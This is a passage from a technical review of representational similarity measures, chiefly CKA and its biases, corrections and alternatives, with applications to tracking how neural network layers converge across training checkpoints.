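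They also used the method to remove block structure, by training ResNet-34 networks of two, four and five times the standard width to imitate the CKA map of a standard-width one. Accuracy changed from 93.9% to 93.3% at two times the width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. Similar experiments with a VGG-style convolutional network lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

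The training objective didn't specify how the network should reach the target map. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers they had made similar. They found that training had moved part of a single class far from all the other images, creating outliers much like the ones in their theorem.

These experiments show that CKA can change greatly while accuracy barely changes, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Davari and colleagues write that they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA in general, and that many applications may never encounter the changes they studied. The extra training also altered the networks' activations, so the new scores reflected real geometric differences. It would be a mistake to infer from a low score that two checkpoints classify differently, or from a high score that they have learned the same features.

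### Are the large activations a flaw in the measure?

One reply to these criticisms is that dominant examples reflect a real property of the network, so a similarity measure should detect them. Nguyen and colleagues provide good evidence for this property. They took the top-left pixel of each dominant image and filled a whole image with its colour. In the ResNet-164 whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white images produced much smaller ones. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds showed the opposite pattern. Randomly altering the colours of training images also reduced the block structure.

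The blocks also seem to reflect real redundancy. In their earlier paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe on each layer. Probe accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer inside a block, but it rose steadily through networks without a block. Deleting groups of layers from the middle stage of a network with block structure also reduced accuracy only slightly. These accuracy results support the reading that the layers in a block do similar work. CKA alone couldn't establish this, because the high similarity depended on a few images.

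However, networks don't appear to need the large component. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of its variance. This eliminated the block structure without reducing accuracy.

| Training data | Depth | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 164 layers | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 218 layers | 74.1% | 75.1% |
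| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 layers | 77.8% | 79.2% |

Networks trained with the penalty from different random starting weights also resembled each other more. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the penalty may affect training in other ways, so the small gains in accuracy don't prove that the large component was harmful.

Both sides of the argument are partly right. CKA correctly detects that the network reacts very strongly to blue backgrounds. But someone reading a convergence curve usually wants to know how the layer responds to all the inputs, and the score gives very little information about most of them.

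### Removing examples, components or distances

The most direct remedy is to remove the dominant examples and compute CKA again. A checkpoint study must use the same inputs at both checkpoints, but different examples may dominate at each, so a researcher would need to remove every input that dominates at either one.

Removing the first principal component also works, but it discards any useful information that component carries about ordinary inputs. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing it changed the layer map little in networks without block structure, so the remedy is fairly safe to try.

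Another option is to replace CKA's dot product with a different kernel. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel, which compares only the directions of two activation vectors. They also tried a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, under which similarity falls towards zero with distance, so all distant points count as about equally dissimilar. The choice of kernel made little difference in a small network but mattered much more in wide and deep networks, where the linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks. Neither alternative solved the problem, because both still separated the dominant images from the rest. Removing those images eliminated the blocks under every kernel.

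Davari and colleagues found that Gaussian-kernel CKA also dropped sharply when they moved one of their two artificial clusters. A very narrow kernel, with a width of 0.2 times the median distance between inputs, was unaffected, but it captures only very local relationships, and they considered it much less informative overall.

### Extreme tokens in language models

Language models can have even larger outliers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) documents extremely large activations, usually on the first token of a text, in models including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues found that the first token's activation vector typically becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer in the middle layers (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025).

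They proved that such a token must dominate the layer's variance. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Before centring, the direction with the largest share accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If a text has 128 tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that share is over 99.98%.

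In Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the massive activations appeared around step 1,000 and lasted until the end of training. To test whether these activations concentrate the layers' variance in a few directions, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward layer's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B. This kept that token's vector at most twice as long as the others, and the layers' variance remained spread over more directions.

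This work didn't measure CKA. The likely effect on CKA depends on what each row of the activation matrix represents. If each row is a token, the first tokens occupy the same rows at every checkpoint. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in the language model Qwen3-4B, the extreme token's activations stay nearly constant across different inputs. If this also holds in other models, CKA between two late checkpoints could be almost exactly 1 in the middle layers, even if the representations of all the other tokens were unrelated.

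If each row is instead the last token of a text, the first token's activations don't enter the matrix. If each row is the average over a text's tokens and all the texts have the same length, a constant first token adds the same amount to every row, and centring removes it. If the lengths differ, it adds more to the rows of shorter texts, and CKA may mostly measure differences in length.

Extreme tokens can also make different layers look alike. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that the first token's activations stay similar even between distant layers of Llama models, while other tokens' activations gradually diverge. *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.998 among layers 6 to 12 of a language model that generates text by filling in masked words, and cites this to support replacing those layers with a single repeated block. The layers may well be redundant, but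 a few extreme tokens could produce the same score, so repeating the comparison without them would be useful.

Removing the first token doesn't always remove every massive activation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) tested Gemma models with and without the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Without it, massive activations disappeared in Gemma 7B and two Gemma 2 models, but remained in three Gemma 3 models at a much smaller size. In Llama 2 70B, massive activations also occurred on some numerical tokens, such as "0" and "2". Identifying extreme tokens by the size of their activations is therefore safer than identifying them by position.

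Some researchers remove dimensions of the activations instead of tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) removed the one, three or five most influential "rogue dimensions" in language models to measure their effect on similarity scores. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with CKA, comparing GPT-2's activations on clean and corrupted text after removing the five dimensions with the highest variance on the clean text. This is reasonable because outliers in language models tend to occupy a few fixed dimensions (*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, 2025). However, the corrected score is no longer fully invariant to rotation, since a rotation could spread the outliers over many dimensions.

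### Comparing the order of distances

Another approach is to compare only the order of distances and ignore their sizes. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposed two such measures. The Triplet Similarity Index takes three inputs and compares the first input's distance to the second with its distance to the third. The score is the share of triplets for which the same distance is smaller in both representations. The Quadruplet Similarity Index instead compares the distance between one pair of inputs with the distance between another pair. On either index, two unrelated representations score about 0.5, barring ties, and perfect agreement scores 1.

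An outlier can affect only the triplets that include it, however far away it is. If 2% of 1,000 inputs move, about 94% of triplets (0.98³) contain none of them, so the triplet score between the original and altered data can't fall below about 0.94.

Soares and colleagues tested this on 10,000 activation vectors from a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. They moved 2% of the vectors farther and farther in random directions. CKA eventually fell to near zero, while both ordinal scores remained high. SVCCA and PWCCA also declined noticeably, but less than CKA.

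The ordinal measures also gave sensible convergence curves. Soares and colleagues compared checkpoints of a vision transformer with its final state, averaging over five runs. Both scores began near 0.5 and rose steadily to 1. When they compared the checkpoints with the final state of a separately trained transformer, the scores increased but stayed below 1.

The triplet score can be estimated from a random sample of triplets. By the bound that Soares and colleagues give, about 18,400 triplets are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95% probability, regardless of the number of inputs.

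These measures limit the influence of dominant examples, but the order of distances still depends mostly on high-variance directions. So, like CKA, they may miss a necessary feature with little variance.

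## Tests against behaviour, untrained networks and sample size (from 2021)

The arguments for each measure so far depend on which changes it should ignore, and researchers disagree about that. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed resolving this by looking at network behaviour. Under its criteria, a good measure has sensitivity, meaning it reacts to changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity, meaning it ignores changes that don't.

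### Two checks on BERT

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Such models behave much alike, so layer 7 of one should be closer to layer 7 of the other than to a distant layer of its own network. PWCCA failed this check because it gave a larger distance between the two seventh layers than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. CKA passed when layer 7 was compared with layers as close as 4 and 10.

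They also tested the Procrustes distance, an older measure that most earlier papers had ignored. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

d² = min over rotations Q of ‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here ‖XᵀY‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Ding and colleagues first scale both matrices to length 1, so d² is 2 minus twice the normalised Bures similarity. On the specificity check, the Procrustes distance came between the other two measures and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

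The sensitivity test involved deleting a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and training a linear probe on what remained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A measure counted as detecting the damage once it rated the damaged layer as further from the original than the same layer of a separately trained network was. With all components in place, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

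| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA falls slowly as low-variance directions are deleted because it squares the variances, which gives the largest ones more weight. After a deletion, the CKA between the original and the damaged layer is the square root of the share of Σλᵢ² that remains, where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction. The Bures similarity is the square root of the remaining share of Σλᵢ. If a layer has 768 directions and λᵢ is proportional to 1/i, deleting all but the top 23 leaves a CKA of 0.99 and a Bures similarity of 0.72.

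A CKA curve could therefore suggest that a checkpoint has converged when it matches the final network in only its 23 largest directions, even though a probe would still show a gap of 17 percentage points.

### Correlation with behaviour

Two checks on one type of model are limited evidence, so Ding and colleagues turned them into a general procedure. They collect a set of representations that differ in random seed, depth or deleted components, and pick the one with the highest accuracy as the reference. For every other representation, they compute its distance from the reference, using the measure being tested, and its difference in accuracy. The measure's score is the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences, which is 1 if larger distances always go with larger differences in accuracy.

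Some of the accuracies come from probes, and others from running the whole network on data unlike its training data, such as sentence pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. The activations always come from ordinary data.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and depth, BERT | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and depth, BERT | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
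| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds, BERT | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds, BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | Probe, 100 image classes | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed and depth, ResNet-14 | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
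| Seed, ResNet-14 | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The gaps are where the layers had more neurons than there were inputs, so PWCCA couldn't be used.

Procrustes distance is steady but not outstanding. On the six language tests it came second five times and first once, whereas CKA and PWCCA each came last at least twice. On images it did about as well as CKA. I would give little weight to the differences in the last row or the numerical row, because no measure did well there.

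The results on misleading sentence pairs complicate the idea of specificity, because they show that some of PWCCA's sensitivity to random seeds, which looked like a fault in the first check, reflects real differences in behaviour. The models in that test shared their pretraining and did about equally well on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly detected these differences from activations on ordinary sentences, and PWCCA did so best.

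None of these tests used checkpoints from a single training run. The procedure would be easy to apply to such checkpoints, with the final checkpoint as the reference and probe accuracy at each earlier checkpoint as the behaviour.

### A larger benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of their six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. For three others, they train groups of networks differently, for example with shuffled labels or artificial shortcuts in the data, and check whether networks from the same group score as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get further apart.

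No measure was best for all three types of data. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half, while SVCCA didn't stand out. Jaccard similarity, which compares only the nearest neighbours of each input, was best for images, though few researchers use it.

The rank correlations below are for BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on 100 classes of photographs.

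| Test | CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in predictions, BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.32 |
| Differences in predictions, ResNet-18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Distance between layers, BERT | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Distance between layers, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The layer-distance test is the most relevant to layer maps because it compares layers within one network. On ResNet-18, SVCCA and PWCCA barely reflected the order of the layers, which is a good reason to prefer CKA for layer maps of image networks. The other five tests used only the last hidden layer, so they provide little evidence about the lower layers involved in claims about bottom-up convergence.

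The benchmark also included a version of the Procrustes distance that skips the scaling to length 1. In one test of whether the measure could separate BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, skipping the scaling raised the score from 0.49 to 0.86. Activations often grow or shrink during training, so a checkpoint study that uses the Procrustes distance needs to state whether it scales them.

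### Comparison with model stitching

Model stitching, which Godfrey and colleagues used to join separately trained networks, measures behaviour more directly. It connects the networks with a small trainable layer and scores how well the combination works. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that CKA correlates strongly with stitching scores when the joining layer can only rotate and scale, as one would hope, since CKA ignores exactly those changes. The paper also found that stitching is often asymmetric: one representation can predict a second even when the second can't predict the first. CKA would miss this because it gives the same score in both directions.

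Stitching can also mislead, however, so it is not a ground truth for judging CKA. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compared stitching with CCA and CKA, and found that the usual method, which trains the joining layer to do well on the task, can rate very distant layers as very similar. It often even rated a layer as more similar to another layer of its network than to itself. This is probably because the joining layer produces activations that are unlike any the upper layers normally receive but still lead to the right answers. Training the joining layer to reproduce the original activations avoided these problems.

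In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a network on images in which the colour of an added pixel indicated the class. It did barely better than chance on normal images. But when they stitched its deep layers into a normal network and tested the combined network on images with the pixel, the predictions agreed closely with the normal network's. The agreement fell to chance when they fitted the joining layer on artificial images that the pixel-trained network represents almost exactly as it represents real ones.

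### Inputs that already resemble each other

Two similar photographs tend to produce similar activations in the first few layers of a network, whatever its weights. CKA can therefore give two unrelated networks a high similarity score just because both were given the same photographs.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with the first layer of ResNet-18 on 20 photographs from CIFAR-10. They made two random networks by adding a lot of independent noise to every weight of a trained one. They also compared the trained network with a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which one would expect to keep many of the same low-level features.

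| Pair of networks | CKA | CKA after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Ordinary CKA rates the random pair as more alike, and the correction reverses the order.

The correction is a regression. Let K be a layer's table of similarities between inputs, and K⁰ the same kind of table computed from the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues subtract as much of K⁰ from K as fits:

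dK = K − αK⁰, with α = ⟨K, K⁰⟩ / ⟨K⁰, K⁰⟩

They do this for both networks, remove each result's negative eigenvalues and rescale it so that it is again a valid table of similarities, and then compute CKA as usual. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly still does not change the corrected score.

Suppose two layers each have a CKA of 0.9 with the raw inputs, and the rest of their tables is unrelated. The CKA between the layers is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, but subtracting the part that both tables share with the inputs reduces it to zero.

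The random pair's similarity is still rather high after the correction, at 0.43. The correction assumes that the input similarities simply add to the layer's own, which may not be quite true, and 20 photographs are very few for a layer of this size.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and tested whether each pair scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, every trained pair did so on the corrected score. On ordinary CKA, either none or 28% did, depending on how the random networks were made. In the last two blocks, no pair did on either score, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes and the networks' high-level features really differ.

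Another of their experiments is close to a checkpoint study because it compares a model before and after further training. They fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian text and compared each result with the original. They expected languages less like English to change the model more. The rank correlation between language similarity and model similarity was −0.36 with ordinary CKA, the opposite sign to the one expected, and 0.92 with the correction.

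The gains were much smaller elsewhere. The average correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145 for predicting how networks would differ in accuracy on corrupted images. The correction helps mostly in shallow layers. It can also remove too much, because a network may have learned to preserve some of the similarities between its inputs.

### Too few inputs

CKA also gives high scores to unrelated data when there are few inputs relative to neurons. Suppose two layers contain only independent random numbers with variance 1. In a layer with p neurons, each input's dot product with itself is about p, while its dot product with any other input is about √p, because positive and negative terms mostly cancel. With enough neurons, both layers' tables of dot products have much larger values on the diagonal than elsewhere, so they look alike.

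Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the resulting score. For two layers of equal width and n inputs it reduces to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

| Neurons | 100 inputs | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
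| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 16,384 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.62 |

Every score in this table should be 0. The inflation is less severe than for CCA, which becomes completely uninformative once neurons outnumber inputs, but researchers often report scores like 0.80 as strong similarity.

Real layers don't spread their activity evenly over all their neurons, so the table overstates the problem for most of them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) relates the chance score to the participation ratio, a layer's effective number of directions. If we shuffle one layer's inputs so that the rows no longer correspond, the average CKA is √(D₁D₂)/(n − 1), where D₁ and D₂ are the layers' participation ratios. For two layers with participation ratios of 100, the average is 0.10 with 1,000 inputs and 0.50 with 200.

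This can affect convergence curves because participation ratios can change during training. If a layer starts using more directions, its chance score against the final checkpoint rises, which may raise the curve. Like CCA, ordinary CKA may favour the wide convolutional layers near the input.

The remedy is a different estimator. The numerator of CKA estimates a quantity called HSIC, which measures statistical dependence. The debiased version sets the diagonals of both tables to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and adjusts the centring to match:

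HSIC = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1 / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

Here 1 is a column of ones, and tr(K̃L̃) is the sum of the products of matching entries in K̃ and L̃. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in the numerator and in both terms of the denominator. Its scores for unrelated data average close to 0 and can be slightly negative.

Murphy and colleagues tested ordinary and debiased CKA on brain recordings, where inputs are scarce. They compared the layers of two image networks with scans of people looking at the same 720 photographs. Ordinary CKA scores were high but hardly fell when the researchers shuffled the scans so that they no longer matched the photographs. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for correctly matched scans of early visual areas.

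Shuffling can also correct the score directly. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recomputes the similarity for many random pairings of the inputs, then rescales the real score so that anything below a high percentile of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. According to *From Plato to Aristotle*, this can reverse the order of two scores if their chance levels differ. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers.

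Neither debiasing nor shuffling removes the effect of similar inputs. Two random networks given the same photographs really do represent many of the same ones as alike, so their debiased CKA can still be high. A careful study of early layers needs both corrections.

### Too few neurons

Recording only some of a layer's neurons has the opposite effect, lowering both CKA and CCA, as Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) showed in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. A small sample of neurons gives a poor estimate of the layer's principal directions, especially those with less variance, and the estimated directions overlap less with those of the other representation.

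The error from recording too few neurons can change which model ranks as more similar to the brain. In an artificial example with 200 inputs, Kang and colleagues built two models of a brain area. One matched the area's three largest directions, and the other matched the next three more closely. The second model was more similar overall, but the first scored higher when only 30 neurons were recorded. They propose a correction that estimates how much each direction has blurred and uses this to estimate the true similarity. In a test where the true similarity was 1, the correction gave a value close to 1 with about 20 neurons.

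The debiased estimator corrects for few inputs, but *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that it still underestimates similarity when some neurons are missing. The paper derives an estimator that corrects for both.

Most checkpoint studies can avoid the issue because they have access to every neuron. It arises when researchers keep a random subset of neurons to save memory, which makes the scores too low, especially for layers that rely on many small directions.

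### Which CKA?

Two papers that both report "CKA" may use different versions of it. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) examined the published code of five papers and found 12 distinct versions. They differ in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC, and whether the result is a score or an angle. The versions gave widely different values on the same two datasets.

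Rescaling can't convert all the versions into one another, because some rank pairs of datasets differently. The test data had 40 inputs and 20 neurons. The choice of estimator matters a great deal at that size, so the versions would probably disagree less in a study with 10,000 inputs. Still, it is risky to compare the heights of convergence curves from different papers unless each paper states which version it used.

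### Untrained language models

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from different families on 800 reasoning problems, using activations at the last token of each problem. CKA averaged 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between randomly initialised versions of the same models.

Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training drives them apart. Part of this result may instead come from the small number of inputs. The study used ordinary CKA, and several of the models have 4,096 neurons per layer. By the formula above, random numbers of that size would score 0.84 on 800 inputs. If untrained models spread their activity over more directions than trained ones do, the small sample alone could produce much of the gap between their scores.

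However, it can't easily explain all of it. Usama and Chang also measured how many of each problem's five nearest neighbours two models share. The overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Untrained models therefore do represent many of the same problems as similar. The problems came from four datasets with different formats, which even random weights may be enough to separate.

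Another of their baselines is harder to interpret. CKA was 0.000 at the embedding layer, before any processing, which they attribute to the models' different vocabularies. But ordinary CKA between unrelated activations should be slightly above zero. If every prompt ended with the same token, the embedding at that position would be identical for all 800 problems, and centring would reduce it to zero. The score would then be unrelated to the models' vocabularies.

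### Where a convergence curve starts

These results come from comparing separate networks, but they also imply that a convergence curve need not start at zero, because its first point compares the untrained network with its final state on the same inputs.

Under CKA, as under CCA, layers near the input may already be similar to their trained state before training, but for a different reason. An untrained layer near the input resembles the input because it has had little chance to transform it. If the layer still resembles the input after training, its first and last states must resemble each other. Angular CKA makes this precise because it obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a layer's CKA with the raw inputs is 0.95 before training and 0.90 afterwards. These values correspond to angles of 18 and 26 degrees, so the two states are at most 44 degrees apart, and their CKA is at least 0.72.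 For an upper layer with values of 0.5 and 0.3, the same argument gives no minimum.

In this made-up example, both layers have covered half the distance to 1 by the middle of training.

| Layer | CKA with final state at step 0 | Halfway through training |
|---|---|---|
| Near the input | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Near the output | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If we call a layer settled when its score reaches 0.90, the lower layer settles halfway through and the upper one much later. But the two layers have made about equal progress, including when we measure it in angles (30% and 32% of the way).

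This is an inference. Cui and colleagues found that input similarity affects shallow layers most, but they didn't follow networks through training, and Usama and Chang compared different models rather than checkpoints of one model. The effect may be too small to change the order in which layers settle.

To test this against an untrained baseline, a researcher would compute debiased CKA for each layer between the final checkpoint and several freshly initialised networks of the same architecture, using the same inputs. If the run's own step-0 checkpoint scores no higher than these networks, its starting similarity comes from the architecture and the inputs rather than from anything specific to that run. The researcher could then measure each layer's progress from its own baseline and see whether the lower layers still converge first. Recomputing the curves with Cui and colleagues' correction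 would show how much of the baseline is due to the inputs.

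## Later tests of the order in which layers settle (from 2020)

Lower layers can appear to settle first because they start out closer to their final state. A layer's activations also depend on every layer below it, so an upper layer may look unfinished only because those lower layers are unfinished, and no baseline corrects for this.

### Change inherited from below

*What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, notes that freezing a neuron's weights doesn't fix its activations if trainable neurons feed into it. In a convolutional network, the connections from trainable to frozen neurons can be cut. In a transformer, the blocks share one signal, so freezing weights leaves these paths open. If we froze a transformer's top block halfway through training, CKA between its activations at that point and at the end of training would usually be below 1, even though the block's weights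 had not changed.

A made-up example shows that inheritance alone can produce a bottom-up order. Suppose a network has 12 layers that all learn at the same rate, and that at some checkpoint each layer's own unfinished learning accounts for a 10-degree turn in its table of similarities between inputs. Suppose also that each layer passes on the turns from below unchanged and adds its own at right angles to them. The cosines then multiply, so the CKA between layer ℓ and its final state is (cos 10°)^ℓ.

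| Layer | CKA with final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 12 | 0.83 |

If we call a layer settled at 0.95, only the first three have settled. As the turn per layer shrinks from 10 degrees to 5, the other nine settle in order from the bottom up.

In real networks, a change in one layer doesn't always affect the layers above it. The next layer's weights can cancel a rotation, and a ReLU discards changes among negative values. How much a lower layer's changes affect an upper layer therefore has to be measured.

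### Other possible causes

*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists three possible accounts of bottom-up convergence. Deeper layers may move further from their starting weights while shallow ones stay close. The loss may be smoother with respect to the shallow layers' weights, which lets them converge faster. Or the gradients reaching the shallow layers may vanish as the loss falls. The first account describes the pattern more than it explains it, but the other two lead to different predictions than inheritance does.

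| Explanation | A layer's own weights | If every layer took equally large steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited change | Need not settle in any order | Upper activations would still change more |
| Smoother loss near the input | Lower layers settle sooner | The order would probably remain |
| Vanishing gradients near the input | Lower layers stop moving | The order would weaken or disappear |

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, found that shallower layers tend to converge faster than deeper ones, which they call layer convergence bias. Their evidence doesn't rest on CCA or CKA. They argue that the loss is smoother for shallower layers because these layers have flatter minima, meaning that the loss rises more slowly as the weights move away from their best values. The gradient then changes less from step to step, so each step is a better guide to the next. They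 also found that shallower layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, which vary slowly as the input changes, while deeper layers usually learn the high-frequency parts. Earlier work had found that networks learn low frequencies sooner.

Measuring each layer's weights directly also avoids inheritance, because a layer's weights change only when training updates them. In *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020) tracked how much each layer of several convolutional networks changed relative to the size of its weights. Later layers changed more than earlier ones.

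Weight measures have the opposite fault to CCA and CKA, since they count changes that don't affect what the network computes, such as a rotation that the next layer's weights undo. A large weight change also doesn't show when a layer finished learning. A layer may also look settled because it never learned much. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* reports that some layers of trained networks can be reset to their initial values without harm, and that many of these barely change during training. Such a layer would score near 1 from the first checkpoint if the layers below it were also stable.

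### Checkpoint maps over 4,000 epochs

Sharon and Dar made the most detailed maps of how image classifiers change during training. They mainly studied ResNet-18, a convolutional network with shortcuts, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. Most runs lasted 4,000 epochs and used Adam with a constant learning rate of 0.0001. The main dataset was CIFAR-10, with correct labels or with 20% label noise, and they repeated some experiments on street-view house numbers (SVHN) and a reduced version of ImageNet. They saved a checkpoint every epoch up to epoch 300, every third epoch up to 900, and every fifth epoch after that.

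Such long runs continue well after the network classifies its whole training set correctly. Sharon and Dar divide them into three phases:

1. The network learns general features.
2. It memorises mislabelled or unusual training images.
3. It keeps changing while already fitting the training set almost perfectly.

In some layers, the phases appear on the checkpoint map as bright squares along the diagonal. Sharon and Dar found no rule for the boundary between the first and second phases that worked in every experiment, so they used the CKA maps to mark it by hand, near the point where error on the mislabelled or unusual images fell fastest. The match between the bright squares and this boundary is therefore partly circular. The boundary between the second and third phases is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the maps. It is the epoch at which training error first falls below 0.001.

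The vision transformer's layers changed together, which Sharon and Dar attribute to its strong shortcut connections. The squares matched the phases in the outputs of blocks 4 to 12, and the transitions were abrupt. In ResNet-18, the squares matched the phases in only some layers, such as the first convolution and the output of the last group of layers.

The synchronised layers are evidence against the idea that every network settles one layer at a time, but they don't show that all the blocks were learning at once. A sudden change in block 4's weights, carried upwards by the shortcuts, would change the maps for blocks 5 to 12 at the same epoch. A bottom-up phase could also have happened too early for these maps to show. In Lange and colleagues' small residual network, most of the change occurred within the first epoch.

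The phases were easier to distinguish when Sharon and Dar trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses one learning rate for all weights, than with Adam. They take this to mean that memorisation has a greater effect on representations under SGD. But the learning rates sometimes differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

### A first layer that drifts back

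A simple bottom-up account wouldn't predict how the first layer of ResNet-18 behaved. Its CKA scores were high throughout training with Adam. But once the network fitted its training data, the layer moved back towards its random starting state and became more similar to that state than to its own best earlier state.

Sharon and Dar looked for the conditions that produce this:

- **Width.** ResNet-18 normally has 64 channels in its first layer. The effect was absent with 32 or 42 channels, although these networks also fitted the training data, and it largely returned with 52.
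- **Adam's normalisation.** Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, plus a tiny constant. Raising the constant from 10⁻⁸ to 0.01 effectively turns off this normalisation, and the effect disappeared.
- **Architecture.** It also occurred in a two-layer convolutional network trained on 1,000 images of clothing, but not in the vision transformer.

Normalisation is necessary but not sufficient, because it was active in the 42-channel network too.

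The layer also became more similar to random initialisations unrelated to the run, so it was probably not returning to its own starting weights. Random and trained filters can score high against each other because both preserve the similarities between images. Filters can change a lot without changing which images the layer represents similarly. Sharon and Dar's result is therefore compatible with an earlier finding that trained first-layer filters differ greatly from random ones, although the two present theirs as a counterexample.

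Sharon and Dar computed CKA on 2,048 test images, in four batches of 512, and averaged the results. These samples may be too small for the first layer of ResNet-18, which outputs more than 65,000 numbers per image, because ordinary CKA can be much too high when neurons outnumber inputs to this extent. They report that using more images made no significant difference, but the small gaps between high scores in the first layer still deserve some caution.

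### Comparing decision regions

Sharon and Dar's other measure uses linear probes instead of CKA. At each epoch, they trained a probe to predict the image classes from a layer's activations. They then compared the probes from two epochs on artificial images. To make these, they picked three training images at random and took a grid of 2,500 points on the plane through them, each point a blend of the three. They did this for 500 planes. The score, called decision region similarity, is the share of these 1.25 million points that both probes put in the same class.

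This measure can detect a feature with little variance if the probe uses it to separate classes. It ignores changes that don't affect the classification, however large. But the probes add some randomness, and most of the blended images don't resemble any image in the dataset. The measure also doesn't solve the problem of inheritance, since the probe reads activations that depend on all the layers below.

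In ResNet-18, the first layer's scores covered a much wider range than its CKA scores, so its task-relevant changes were larger than CKA indicated. The scores also confirmed the drift back towards random representations, but sometimes the first layer differed from its random state again by the end of training.

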